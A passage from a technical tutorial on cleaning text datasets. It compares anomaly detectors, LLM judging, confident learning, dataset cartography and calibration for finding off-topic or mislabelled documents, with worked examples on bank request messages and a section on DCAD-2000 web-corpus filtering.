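Someone with only the corpus could instead show a batch of it to a language model and ask which texts don't belong. In the Bloomberg study *Can LLMs Find a Needle in a Haystack?*, Barrett, Bajaj and Kingan (2025) tried this with 500 texts at a time. In one task, they hid a few posts about operating systems or window software among posts about PC and Mac hardware. GPT-4o scored between 49% and 52%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview did no better. Many of the scores just below 50% came from runs in which the model found none of the off-topic texts. Two older methods that don't use a large language model scored 56% to 77% on the same posts.

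The models often picked texts for their style or for particular words, such as the mention of a currency, instead of their subject. GPT-4o did better on Reuters news, at 54% to 83%. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but the request is vague because a text can be odd in many ways and the request doesn't specify which one matters.

Fitting a detector on the uncleaned corpus makes sense when off-topic text is rare, varied and distant in subject, or when nobody can list what the corpus should contain. Reviewers who read the documents ranked most anomalous also learn which minor subjects are valid, which helps in the next round of filtering.

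### With a reference set or a list of wanted subjects

The bank can fit a nearest-neighbour detector on a reference set of known good text and choose the cut-off with the p-values of Bates and colleagues. This is probably the best choice when the wanted text is defined by a style or format that is hard to name. However, the set needs several examples of every valid kind of text, whereas a list of subjects needs only a word or two for each.

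#### How category names help

OOCD, which is short for out-of-category detection, turns a list of names into a classifier without any labelled documents.

1. Learn an embedding space from the corpus in which words, documents and subjects all have positions. Training places each subject near the word that names it and pushes the subjects apart.
2. Measure the relevance $r(d,c)$ of each document $d$ to each subject $c$, and turn these values into shares that add up to 1:

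$$\hat y_c(d)=\frac{\exp(r(d,c)/T)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(r(d,c')/T)}$$

3. Take the document's largest share as its confidence, and train a neural classifier on the confident documents only, with the shares as labels.
4. Rank the whole corpus by the classifier's highest probability for any subject. The documents at the bottom are the candidates for removal.

$T$ controls how sharply the shares favour the most relevant subject, and Lee and colleagues set it to 0.1. Suppose the bank lists the subjects "card", "transfer" and "balance". If "I've lost my card" has relevances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its largest share is 96%. A football message with a relevance of 0.2 for all three has a largest share of 33%.

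Step 3 leaves out doubtful documents so that the classifier doesn't learn from off-topic ones with made-up labels. Without this selection, AUROC fell from 93% to 85% on the news corpus with sports and politics as the wanted sections. The classifier also uses context that the embedding misses. With hockey, tennis, basketball and golf as the wanted subjects, the embedding ranked a baseball report among the 20% most relevant articles, probably because of words like "game" and "matchup", while the classifier put it in the bottom 14%.

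If the list has only one subject, the formula gives every document a share of 100%, so the method needs at least two. A valid message that fits two subjects equally well, such as one that scores 0.6 for both "card" and "transfer", gets only about 50%, not far above the football message. A bank with 77 similar kinds of request should therefore list a few broad subjects that cover all of them. Broad names can work, since Lee and colleagues used names like "sports" and "politics" in two of their scenarios.

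Names help much less when off-topic documents are rare. Lee and colleagues also measured what share of the removed documents are off-topic when the number removed equals the number of off-topic documents in the corpus. For the news corpus with all 26 subjects wanted, that number is 113. About 36% of the removed articles would be off-topic with OOCD, against 33% with average distance. Most of the removed articles would be valid with either method, so a person still needs to check them.

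Lee and colleagues tried using the names only to collect a reference set of confident documents, then training CVDD, a one-class method, on that set. On the news corpus, with science, business and arts as the wanted subjects, CVDD scored 34% or 41%, depending on how they measured relevance, while OOCD scored at least 94% on both measures. CVDD learns what the wanted documents have in common, which may be very little when they cover several subjects. Lee and colleagues did not try nearest neighbours on the same documents.

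#### Letting a language model judge each document

A language model can also score each document against a list of wanted subjects. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AD-LLM* on five text datasets, against the best of 18 detectors fitted on clean text. Given only the names of the wanted subjects, GPT-4o beat the best detector on two datasets. When the prompt also named the unwanted category, it beat the best detector on all five, with AUROC between 93% and 99%. The biggest gain was on the news dataset N24News, where adding that name raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 77% to 99%. The much smaller Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, beat the best detector on three datasets when given both the wanted and unwanted names.

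The bank should therefore list known kinds of junk as well as the wanted subjects. This helps only with junk that someone has already noticed, and the unwanted text in these tests was a single known category.

Barrett and colleagues found the same effect on their own data. GPT-4o scored at chance level on the newsgroup posts without the wanted and unwanted topics, and 92% to 95% with them. With the topics, it also scored about 98% on Reuters news and 80% on passages from Wikipedia biographies, where the task was to separate accounts of people's careers from accounts of their lives.

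The disadvantage is cost, since the model has to read every document. Akbiyik, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs*, put the cost of extracting the main text of web pages with a language model at $15,000 per million pages. At that rate, the bank would pay at most $150 for its 10,000 messages, which are far shorter than web pages, but a billion pages would cost $15 million. A language model is probably the best option for a small corpus with a clear list of subjects, while OOCD or a reference set makes more sense for a very large corpus.

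### With some off-topic documents already marked

Marked examples show a detector which departures from the normal matter. TripletAD, which Wadhwa and Nath (2026), in *TripletAD*, introduced in November 2026, trains a small network on top of existing embeddings. Each training step uses three documents: an anchor $a$, another document $p$ of the same kind (both off-topic or both normal), and a document $n$ of the opposite kind. The network turns them into new embeddings $z$ and reduces

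$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert z_a-z_p\rVert-\lVert z_a-z_n\rVert+1\big)$$

The loss is zero once the anchor is at least one unit closer to the document of its own kind than to the document of the opposite kind. Every trio contains at least one marked off-topic document, so if 1% of the training data is off-topic, each of those documents appears about a hundred times per pass. A final layer learns to turn the new embedding into a score that is higher, on average, for marked documents than for normal ones.

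Nine of the 28 embedding datasets in the test are text. The others are images, speech and photographs of industrial parts, and TripletAD's largest lead was on speech. On five of the text datasets, Wadhwa and Nath deleted anomalies until they made up 1% of the data. TripletAD's mean average precision on these five was 22%, compared with 18% for the next best method. On the other four text datasets, which naturally contain 3% to 4% anomalies, it averaged 94%, the same as an older contrastive training method. Its advantage also disappears when about 5% of the data is anomalous.

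Having marked examples seems to matter more than the choice among these methods. On N24News, TripletAD had an average precision of 88%, compared with 44% for the best detector in Yang and colleagues' comparison, which was trained only on normal text. On spam text messages, the figures were 95% and 61%. The test sets differed, but TripletAD's contained a smaller share of anomalies, which would normally lower its average precision. TripletAD also used BERT embeddings, which are weaker than those used by the best detector on N24News.

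The experiments were easier than cleaning a real corpus in two ways. The test anomalies came from the same category as the marked ones, so the results don't show how well the method finds new kinds of off-topic text. Wadhwa and Nath also marked every anomaly in the training data. When they wanted fewer examples, they deleted the extra anomalies instead of leaving them among the normal documents. If the bank marked 40 of its 200 off-topic messages and trained on the whole file, the other 160 would be treated as normal. Training on the marked messages against a reference set would be safer.

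The bank would need more than a handful of marked messages. With 10 to 20, no method in the comparison was consistently best, and Wadhwa and Nath didn't test fewer than 10. Reading 100 random messages would turn up about two to mark, while reading 100 of the 500 highest-scoring messages in the earlier example would turn up about 30. The detector already finds messages like those 30, so the bank should also add any others it comes across elsewhere.

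This approach is the best choice when off-topic text comes in a few recurring kinds, such as templated spam or messages that a faulty form keeps sending to the wrong file. A list of wanted subjects or a reference set is better for catching new kinds of off-topic text.

### Removing only part of a document

Many web pages contain a good article surrounded by menus, adverts and links to other stories. Removing the page loses the article, and keeping it leaves the clutter in the corpus. Akbiyik and colleagues built SORE (Semantic Outlier Removal) to filter such pages piece by piece:

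1. Split the page into sentences or paragraphs and compute an embedding of each with a multilingual model. Do the same for the page's title and description.
2. Take the segments closest to the title and description, for example the closest 10% or 20%, as the core of the page.
3. Measure how far every other segment is from the core, and from a stored list of typical unwanted phrases such as "Read more", "Subscribe" and "All rights reserved".
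4. Delete a segment if it is too close to an unwanted phrase or too far from the core, and record the reason.

On about 200 pages whose main text people had extracted by hand, SORE had a precision of 70% and a recall of 84%, so 30% of the text it kept was clutter and it removed 16% of the article text. ReadabilityJS, a widely used tool that relies on a page's HTML structure, had a precision of 57% and a recall of 94%. The best language-model prompt had a precision of 90% and a recall of 71%.

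SORE cost $600 per million pages with the cheaper of two commercial embedding models, and took 0.2 seconds per page. The language model cost 25 times as much and took 2.5 seconds. ReadabilityJS cost $7 per million pages, so SORE is worth its price only if the extra precision matters.

Short phrases are hard to filter correctly. "Home" accounted for 9,777 removals, but only 51% of them were correct, because the word can appear in an article as well as in a menu. The distance rule can remove a quotation or digression that belongs to the article but is far from the page's title. When SORE deletes an unexpectedly large part of a page, the production system uses a more cautious extraction instead. SORE also needs a title or description to compare the text with, so it would be little use on one-sentence bank messages.

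#### Scoring single words

Token-level detectors give an anomaly score to each word. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026) began this line of work in *Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection* with TokenCore, which stores an embedding of every word in a set of normal documents. It scores each new word by its distance to the nearest stored embedding, then averages the word scores to score the document. This method takes far more memory and computation than scoring whole documents. If documents average 12 words, there are 12 times as many embeddings to store and 144 times as many distances to calculate.

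Averaging can also hide a single bad word. In a 200-word document where one word scores 10 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.045. Using the highest word score instead avoids this, but then one valid but unusual word, such as "ABA", can make a whole message look wrong.

*SIM* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, September 2026) splits each word's embedding into blocks so that a deviation in a few coordinates isn't hidden by hundreds of normal ones. The detector learns from artificial anomalies, made by moving the embeddings of normal words away from their neighbours without changing their distance from the centre of the data. It uses the highest word score as the document's score.

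*DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives each word two scores. The first is based on the word's form, such as its length, digits and punctuation, and on how well it fits the words beside it. The second measures how badly networks trained on normal text reconstruct the word's embedding. A small network then combines several summaries of the word scores, including the maximum, into a score for the document.

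TokenCore, SIM and DiFA were tested on the same data sets. At finding bad documents among text messages with inserted gibberish, TokenCore had an AUROC of 59%, SIM 89% and DiFA 91%. On ungrammatical sentences, the figures were 66%, 70% and 73%. At finding individual bad words in the grammar test, DiFA's form-based score alone reached 94%, while its meaning-based score reached only 57%. On restaurant reviews, where negative wording counted as the anomaly, the form-based score reached 79% and the meaning-based score 91%.

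None of these tests involved off-topic documents, and in two of them the anomalies were text that many corpora should keep. A negative restaurant review is valid text, and someone writing in a second language may well produce sentences like those in the grammar test. The test sets are small, with only 50 negative reviews and 30 ungrammatical sentences, and all three methods learned from normal documents alone. The most plausible use of these methods for removing off-topic documents is to highlight the words behind a high score, so that whoever checks the list can quickly see that a message scored high because of "ABA".

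## Finding mislabelled documents

When someone labels the message "I've lost my card" as "failed transfer", a detector that compares it with the whole corpus gives it a low anomaly score, because only the pairing of text and label is unusual.

A label that doesn't fit its text is an example of what Valko (2011), in *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning*, calls a conditional anomaly, a value that is unusual only given the item's other values. In one of Valko's examples, a young patient receives a drug dose that is common among older patients but unusual for someone of that age. Similarly, a document $x$ may be mislabelled if its recorded label $y$ has a low probability given the text, $P(y\mid x)$.

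### Distance from the class mean

The simplest method ranks documents by their distance from the class average instead of estimating that probability. It puts "I've lost my card" near the top of the failed-transfer list.

Larson and colleagues tested how well this finds planted and real errors. They took 20 kinds of request from a working dialogue system and added messages from the others to each, so that planted errors made up between 1% and 8% of each kind. To collect real errors, they paid workers to write 2,250 paraphrases of 30 sentences covering ten requests, dropped the duplicates, and checked the rest by hand, finding 51 errors. The table shows the percentage of errors that were in the top 10% of the list. USE is the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model.

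| Ranking | Planted, 1% | Planted, 2% | Planted, 4% | Planted, 8% | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Shortest message first | 12 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Distance from mean, word counts | 41 | 24 | 24 | 22 | 10 |
| Distance from mean, averaged word embeddings (GloVe) | 55 | 41 | 49 | 39 | 33 |
| Distance from mean, USE | 84 | 83 | 80 | 74 | 38 |

Sorting by length, which needs no model, did surprisingly well on the real errors. These averaged about six tokens and the correct messages about eight, whereas the planted errors were as long as the other messages. Many of the real errors were also vague or garbled, such as "What can I afford?" under account balance. These don't clearly belong to another class, so a method that finds them isn't necessarily good at finding messages filed under the wrong class.

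The 38% figure may be too low. Larson and colleagues also report average precision, which is a different measure, but the two figures differ by at most 0.04 for all twelve rankings they tried on the real messages. They write that the top 20% of the USE list held over 85% of the real errors. With only 51 errors, a jump from 38% to 85% is possible, but a mix-up between two columns would also explain it.

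Klie and colleagues could not reproduce the good results that Larson and colleagues reported for distance from the mean. They reimplemented 18 ways of finding label errors and tried them on nine datasets, three of which consist of whole texts. On those three, distance from the mean had an average precision of 0.14 for travel queries, 0.03 for long film reviews and 0.08 for short ones, compared with about 0.05, 0.02 and 0.05 for a random order. Larson and colleagues' code and data were no longer available, so Klie and colleagues could not confirm the reason. They suspect that distances are not very informative in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, and that paraphrases of a few seed sentences were an easy test. The simpler explanation for film reviews is probably that a negative review filed as positive still resembles the other reviews.

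Even with better embeddings, the method would tend to flag two kinds of correctly labelled item that Valko describes. Fringe points are at the edge of their own class, like "what is the correct ABA?" among requests for a routing number. Isolated points are far from every class, so there is little evidence that any other label would suit them better.

Distance from the class mean can make a correctly labelled message look more suspicious than a mislabelled one. Suppose the average message about a card's arrival is at 0 on a line, and the average message about a broken card is at 3. A broken-card message at 3 is mislabelled as card arrival, and an oddly worded but correctly labelled card-arrival message is at −4. The mislabelled message is 3 from the card-arrival mean and the correct one is 4 from it, so the correct one looks worse. Comparing each message's distances to both means gives the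 right answer, because the mislabelled message is at the broken-card mean, while the odd one is 4 from its own class mean and 7 from the other.

### Confident learning

A classifier compares a document with all the classes at once. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use its predictions in four steps:

1. Divide the corpus into parts, for example four. Train a classifier on three parts and have it predict, for each document in the fourth, a probability for every class. Repeat until every document has predictions from a classifier that never saw its label.
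2. Calculate a threshold for each class $j$. This is the average probability of $j$ among the documents $X_j$ that carry the label $j$:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p_j(x)$$

3. Find each document's likely class, which is the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several do, take the one with the highest probability. If none does, leave the document out of the count.
4. Count the documents for each combination of recorded and likely label. Wherever the two differ, the documents are suspected errors.

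Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with five documents each. The documents labelled A have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25 for A, so the threshold for A is their mean, 0.8. The documents labelled B have probabilities of 0.80, 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.40 for B, so the threshold for B is 0.7.

The last document labelled A has a probability of 0.75 for B, which is above the 0.7 threshold for B, so the method flags it as a likely B. The last document labelled B has a probability of 0.6 for A, which is below the 0.8 threshold for A, so the method doesn't flag it. Its probability for B is also below 0.7, so the method leaves it out of the count.

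| Recorded label | Likely A | Likely B | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Northcutt and colleagues then scale each row so that it sums to the number of documents with that label, which changes the second row to 0 and 5. Dividing the entries by ten, the total number of documents, gives an estimate that 10% of the corpus is B mislabelled as A and that no A documents are mislabelled as B.

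A simpler rule, which Klie and colleagues call "retag", flags every document whose most probable class differs from its label. It would flag both doubtful documents above. Northcutt and colleagues prefer thresholds because classifiers are often more confident about some classes than others. If a classifier tends to give high probabilities to A, the threshold for A is higher, so a moderately high probability no longer counts as evidence that a document belongs to A.

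Klie and colleagues' results don't show that confident learning's thresholds help. On the travel queries, retag had an F1 of 0.81 and confident learning 0.35. On both sets of film reviews, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. The harmonic mean across all nine datasets was 0.49 for retag and 0.39 for confident learning.

Using held-out predictions matters much more. When Klie and colleagues let the classifier predict labels it had already seen in training, confident learning's recall fell by 0.63 on the long film reviews and by 0.82 on the short ones. The classifier had learned the wrong labels along with the right ones.

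The table of counts is useful even if nobody deletes anything, because it shows which classes people confuse. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had the broader label "projectile". A large count between the card arrival and delivery estimate labels would show the bank that they overlap, and rewriting the labelling instructions would fix more messages than deleting individual ones.

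Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label may depend on a document's true class, but not on the document itself. For example, a leopard can be more likely to be labelled a jaguar than a bathtub. Text usually violates this assumption, since annotators are more likely to mislabel a vague message than a clear one. Confident learning can also miss off-topic messages. The probabilities for "Did anyone catch the match last night?" must add up to 1 across the bank's request classes, although none of them fits. If the probabilities are spread thinly, no class reaches its threshold and the message stays in the corpus unflagged.

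### Comparing the shapes of two classes

The thresholds can also make the method too cautious. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, found that confident learning missed most of the errors they had planted in medical images. Their alternative goes back to distances between embeddings, but measures them against both classes:

1. Train a classifier on the uncleaned data, remove its last layer, and use the output of the layer before it as an embedding.
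2. Reduce the embedding to a few dimensions. One runs along the line between the two class means, and the others are random directions.
3. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class, with a method that outliers hardly affect.
4. Divide the item's likelihood under the other class by its likelihood under its own class. Average the likelihoods over ten sets of random directions first, and flag the item if the ratio is above 2.

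In the example of the two card classes, each with a spread of 1, the misfiled message at 3 has a ratio of about 90. The oddly worded message at −4 has a ratio close to zero, so it is not flagged as mislabelled.

Chaudhry and colleagues gave 5% of the images in four datasets a wrong label, then looked for the errors using two networks pretrained on general photographs. With one of the networks, their method found 85% of the errors among chest X-rays, compared with 42% for confident learning. Among images of blood cells, it found 91%, compared with 29%. Its precision on the X-rays was lower than that of confident learning, at 84% compared with 94%. On a small set of breast scans, neither method found more than 8% of the errors.

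They then deliberately mislabelled 10% of the X-rays, removed whatever each method flagged, and trained the model again. It made 34% fewer mistakes on a clean test set after their filter and 6% fewer after confident learning. This suggests that missing an error can hurt the model more than losing a correct example, at least when the dataset has plenty of similar correct examples.

The tests used no text, and their planted errors are easier to find than real ones. The method also handles only two classes at a time, so the bank would have to run it 77 times, each time comparing one type of request with all the others combined. Those combined requests are unlikely to follow a single bell-shaped distribution.

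### Dataset cartography

The methods so far look at a trained classifier. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, instead follow the classifier while it learns. After each epoch, which is one pass through the training data, they record the probability that it gives to the document's recorded label. Two numbers summarise the record over $E$ epochs:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(y\mid x)\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y\mid x)-\hat\mu\big)^2}$$

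Here $p_e$ is the probability after epoch $e$. The mean $\hat\mu$ is the document's confidence and the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ is its variability. Easy documents have high confidence and low variability. Documents with high variability are ambiguous, and those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard-to-learn documents are often mislabelled.

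Invented figures for three bank messages show why two numbers can be better than one:

| Message and label | Probability of the label after each of five epochs | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've lost my card", lost card | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "what is the correct ABA?", routing number | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| "I've lost my card", failed transfer | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

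The model's confidence in the rare valid message's label starts low and rises during training, because other messages about routing numbers support that label. Its confidence in the mislabelled message's label stays low, because every correctly filed lost-card message supports a different one. Cartography can therefore sometimes distinguish rare valid documents from mislabelled ones, which an ordinary anomaly score mixes up.

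This method won't always work. A request that occurs three times in the corpus may be too rare for the model to learn, and its messages would then look mislabelled. A large network that trains for long enough will also memorise wrong labels, which makes it more confident in them.

Cartography trains one classifier instead of several. It also did well in Klie and colleagues' tests, where ranking by confidence alone gave an average precision of 0.98 on the travel queries, 0.49 on the short film reviews and 0.25 on the long ones. The long reviews probably scored so far below the travel queries because their errors were real, whereas the errors in the travel queries and short reviews were planted at random.

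The hard region also contains a lot of good training data. WinoGrande is a set of sentences in which a model has to work out who or what a blank refers to. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the hardest third of it and got 77.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the whole set. On a related test from another source, the hardest third gave 87.2% and the whole set 86.0%. Most labels must be right even in the hardest third, because a model that learned mainly from wrong labels would do worse than guessing. Deleting the whole region would therefore remove some of the most useful examples.

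### Small classes and calibration

Classifiers tend to be less confident about small classes, so methods that rely on confidence will flag too many documents from those classes, whether or not their labels are wrong. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from spam detection, where about a tenth of the text messages were spam and simple keyword rules had supplied the labels. An uncalibrated detector's five most suspicious messages were all labelled spam, and three of those labels were correct.

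Their remedy is calibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. After calibration, the top of the list included two adverts for a free phone that the rules had labelled legitimate.

Chibane and colleagues tested four detectors on 19 datasets of text and tables, with labels from similar rules. The detectors removed documents from small classes faster than from the rest unless they were calibrated, in which case the rates were equal and models trained on the filtered data had a significantly lower test loss. Klie and colleagues also found that calibration significantly improved confident learning on whole texts, although the gain in F1 was at most three points.

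A simpler correction, which shifts the probabilities by each class's average confidence, had little or no effect in tests by Chibane and colleagues. Confident learning uses the same average as its threshold, so its thresholds may not protect small classes as well as hoped.

The bank would need only a small calibration set, since the benefit appeared with dozens of documents and levelled off after about 100. The labels in that set should be correct, because when Chibane and colleagues calibrated on data with the same kinds of error as the training set, the detector did worse than the uncalibrated one as often as it did better. They also used clean validation data to choose how much to remove, so their gains depend on someone having already checked a few labels.

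### What removal did to the trained models

*Data filtering methods for training language models*, a May 2026 study by Shevchenko and Bruches, includes the random-removal controls that many comparisons lack. The largest of its three Russian corpora consists of forum messages in five emotional categories. The other two are RuCoLA, which contains acceptable and unacceptable Russian sentences, and TERRa, which contains pairs of sentences in which the first may or may not imply the second.

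Shevchenko and Bruches used the same Russian version of BERT throughout. For confident learning, they trained it on four different splits of the training data. For cartography, they trained it for ten epochs, sorted the examples by confidence, and removed those below the bend in the curve. They then retrained the model on the rest and tested it on unfiltered data. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

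| Corpus | Method | Removed | Unfiltered | Filtered | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum messages | Confident learning | 1,841 (3.8%) | 0.9353 | 0.9320 | 0.9325 |
| Forum messages | Cartography | 4,558 (9.3%) | 0.9353 | 0.9260 | 0.9237 |
| RuCoLA | Confident learning | 1,567 (18.4%) | 0.6635 | 0.6262 | 0.6096 |
| RuCoLA | Cartography | 1,234 (14.5%) | 0.6635 | 0.6438 | 0.6297 |
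| TERRa | Confident learning | 829 (35.5%) | 0.6444 | 0.6578 | 0.5230 |
| TERRa | Cartography | 256 (11.0%) | 0.6444 | 0.6441 | 0.5851 |

Filtering beat the unfiltered model in one of six cases, confident learning on TERRa. Shevchenko and Bruches write that targeted removal beat random removal on every corpus, but in their table confident learning scored 0.0005 below its control on the forum messages. That is about three messages in a test set of some 6,000, so it is effectively a tie.

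The gain on TERRa is also uncertain. The test set has about 290 pairs, so an improvement of 0.0134 corresponds to roughly four of them. Each result comes from a single training run. Removing 256 random pairs, 11% of the data, lowered the score by almost 0.06, which suggests that scores on this corpus vary a lot from run to run.

The pairs that confident learning flagged on TERRa may not be mostly mislabelled. The model's macro-F1 of 0.64 on this two-class task means that it gets roughly a third of the pairs wrong, and confident learning flagged roughly the same share. It would flag about as many if every label were right and the task were too hard for the model. Nobody checked the flagged pairs by hand, so we can't tell which explanation is correct. But filtering beat random removal by a wide margin, which suggests that the flagged pairs were at least less useful for training than the rest.

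On RuCoLA, 1,289 of the 1,567 examples that confident learning flagged were unacceptable sentences, although this is the smaller class. Cartography flagged 1,234 examples, of which 1,160 were unacceptable. Both filters lowered the score, as one would expect when a filter removes much of an already small class. The random control removed sentences from both classes in proportion, so it doesn't test the effect of the change in class balance.

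The cartography filter also used only confidence, not variability. With its TERRa cut-off of 0.734, it would delete both the message about an ABA, whose confidence is 0.54, and the one filed under failed transfer.

Northcutt and colleagues recommend correcting for lost examples, which Shevchenko and Bruches don't mention doing. After removing suspected errors, they weight each class by its estimated true share of the corpus divided by the share that remains with the correct label. In the example with ten documents, 60% of the corpus is truly B, but only 50% is B with the label B, so each remaining B counts 1.2 times in training.

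#### An app store where cleaning never helped

The clearest negative result comes from app store data rather than text. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) uses a dataset of 870,514 apps, each described by facts such as its rating and the number of days since its last update. The label shows whether the app later disappeared from the store. It is meant to help a model learn which apps break the store's rules, but apps also disappear when their developers lose interest, and a spam app that the store hasn't caught yet has the same label as a legitimate one.

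The September 2026 study used three detectors:

- an Isolation Forest, fitted separately to the apps with each label;
- a rule that flags an app if most of its five nearest neighbours have the opposite label;
- a classifier that flags an app if its held-out prediction differs from the label.

The researchers removed the flagged apps from a training set of 609,359 apps and retrained the model. The unfiltered model had an AUROC of 0.7908. The last column of the table comes from a different test, in which they trained a model only on the flagged apps. That model scored 0.80 with all the available training apps.

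| Flagged by | Apps removed | Change in AUROC | AUROC after training only on flagged apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 30,430 | −0.0026 | 0.60 |
| Neighbours | 162,690 | −0.0056 | 0.36 |
| Classifier | 185,451 | −0.0227 | 0.24 |
| All three | 5,288 | −0.0009 | 0.25 |
| At least one | 275,254 | −0.0218 | 0.39 |

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues take scores below 0.5 in the last column as a sign of wrong labels, since the model learned the opposite of the usual pattern. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the neighbour rule and the classifier select apps whose labels go against the usual pattern, so a model trained on those apps will learn the opposite pattern even if every label is correct. The 0.60 for Isolation Forest is more informative. The apps it selected were unusual, but their labels mostly fitted the usual pattern. Fitting an anomaly detector within each class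 mainly found odd apps rather than wrong labels, the weakness that Valko described.

Two malware scanners provide better evidence that some labels were wrong. Among apps recorded as removed, those that all three detectors flagged appeared only 43% as often as expected in the group that the scanners most firmly confirmed as malicious.

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues give three reasons why cleaning didn't help. The apps that all three detectors flagged were under 1% of the data, too few to affect a score over 261,155 test apps. The larger flagged sets contained many difficult but correctly labelled apps, which the model needs to learn the boundary between the classes. And the test set had the same kinds of label error as the training set, so a model that classified a mislabelled test app correctly would be marked wrong. The study has no random-removal control, but removing 30% of a set this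 large at random would probably have lowered the score only slightly.

### Removing, relabelling or asking a person

After a method flags a document, the bank can delete it, replace its label with the classifier's prediction, or have someone review it. The best choice depends mainly on how many of the flagged labels are wrong.

Suppose a method flags 100 messages, 60 of them mislabelled, and the classifier suggests the right label for 54 of those 60.

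| Action | Wrong labels left among the 100 | Correctly labelled messages lost | Messages to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove all | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Relabel all automatically | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Have a person check | 0, if the person makes no mistakes | 0 | 100 |

Automatic relabelling corrects 54 errors but spoils 40 correct labels and leaves 6 messages with another wrong label. In general, if a share $p$ of the flagged labels is wrong and the suggested label is right for a share $q$ of those, relabelling reduces the number of errors only if

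$$p>\frac{1}{1+q}$$

With two classes, the suggested replacement for a wrong label is always right, so $q$ is 1 and more than half of the flagged labels must be wrong. With 77 classes, $q$ is lower, so an even larger share must be wrong.

Real lists can fall far short of this. When Klie and colleagues tested confident learning on the long film reviews, its precision was 0.77 higher without held-out predictions than with them. Precision can't exceed 1, so it was at most 0.23 with held-out predictions. At that precision, relabelling 100 flagged reviews would correct at most 23 labels and make at least 77 correct labels wrong. The true precision could be somewhat higher, because the dataset's list of known errors came from an earlier round of confident learning that crowd workers checked, and it may be incomplete.

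In the app-store study, relabelling didn't help even for the apps that all three detectors flagged. The AUROC went from 0.7941 to 0.7935. With two settings that flagged more apps, it rose by 0.0001 in one case and fell by 0.0055 in the other. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues still think that relabelling a better-chosen set could work, because it keeps examples that removal would discard.

When the list of suspected errors is unreliable, removing the listed messages is safer than relabelling them automatically, because removal can't create new labelling errors. Removal suits large classes with many similar messages, where losing 40 correctly labelled ones matters little. In a class with only a handful of examples, it can do more harm than the labelling errors.

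Reading the messages is the best choice for a corpus as small as the bank's, and it is the only one of the three methods that can handle messages for which two labels are equally good. Classifiers are poor at finding these because they learn the inconsistent labelling. Klie and colleagues found that inconsistencies made up about three quarters of the hardest errors to detect in a corpus of news articles with labelled names. The reader should be able to choose one label, "both fit" or "neither fits". If readers often answer "both fit" for the same pair of labels, the bank can merge the labels or write a rule for choosing between them.

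Showing the recorded and suggested labels in random order helps keep the reader from siding with the computer or the earlier annotator by default. If there isn't time to read every flagged message, those from small classes should come first.

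## Cleaning web-crawled corpora with anomaly scores

Developers who train a language model on billions of web pages can't have someone read the flagged pages, as the bank can with flagged messages, so their filters usually delete pages that nobody has looked at. Most of these filters apply fixed rules, such as a minimum length. In *DCAD-2000*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025) replaced the rules with an anomaly detector and ran it on more than nine billion documents.

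The DCAD-2000 corpus takes its name from "Data Cleaning as Anomaly Detection". Nearly half of it comes from FineWeb2, and 39% comes from newer pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. The rest comes from MaLA, an older collection in 939 languages, and from the English corpus FineWeb. After cleaning, the corpus has 8.63 billion documents in 2,282 languages and takes up 46.72 terabytes. The paper's breakdown by script adds up to about 39 terabytes after cleaning and 50 before, so it isn't clear what the 46.72 covers. Twenty languages make up about 81% of the documents, and 2,003 languages have fewer than 100,000 each.

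### Why one threshold does not suit every language

Shen and colleagues found that pages in one Common Crawl release average 4,000 words in some languages and only 50 to 100 in others. A rule that deletes pages shorter than 100 words would hardly affect the languages with long pages but would probably delete most pages in the languages with short ones. Document length can also vary between sources in the same language. Chinese documents average 690 words in MaLA and 1,975 in a 2024 Common Crawl release.

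Some of this variation comes from how a program splits a language into words and from whether the language's web pages are mostly news articles or mostly Bible verses, rather than from the quality of the text. Penedo and colleagues point out that choosing thresholds by hand for each language does not scale.

### The eight statistics

DCAD-2000 describes each document by eight numbers. The third column of this table shows what each of them requires, which matters for small languages.

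| Statistic | Faults it can reveal | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Fragments, endless lists | A way to split the text into words |
| Repeated characters | Copying errors, spam ("!!!!!") | Nothing |
| Repeated words | Templates, looping text | A way to split the text into words |
| Special characters | Broken or unstructured text | A list of symbols |
| Stopwords (common words like "the") | Text that isn't natural prose | A list of stopwords for the language |
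| Flagged words | Abuse and profanity | A list of such words for the language |
| Confidence of the language identifier | Wrong or mixed languages | An identifier that knows the language |
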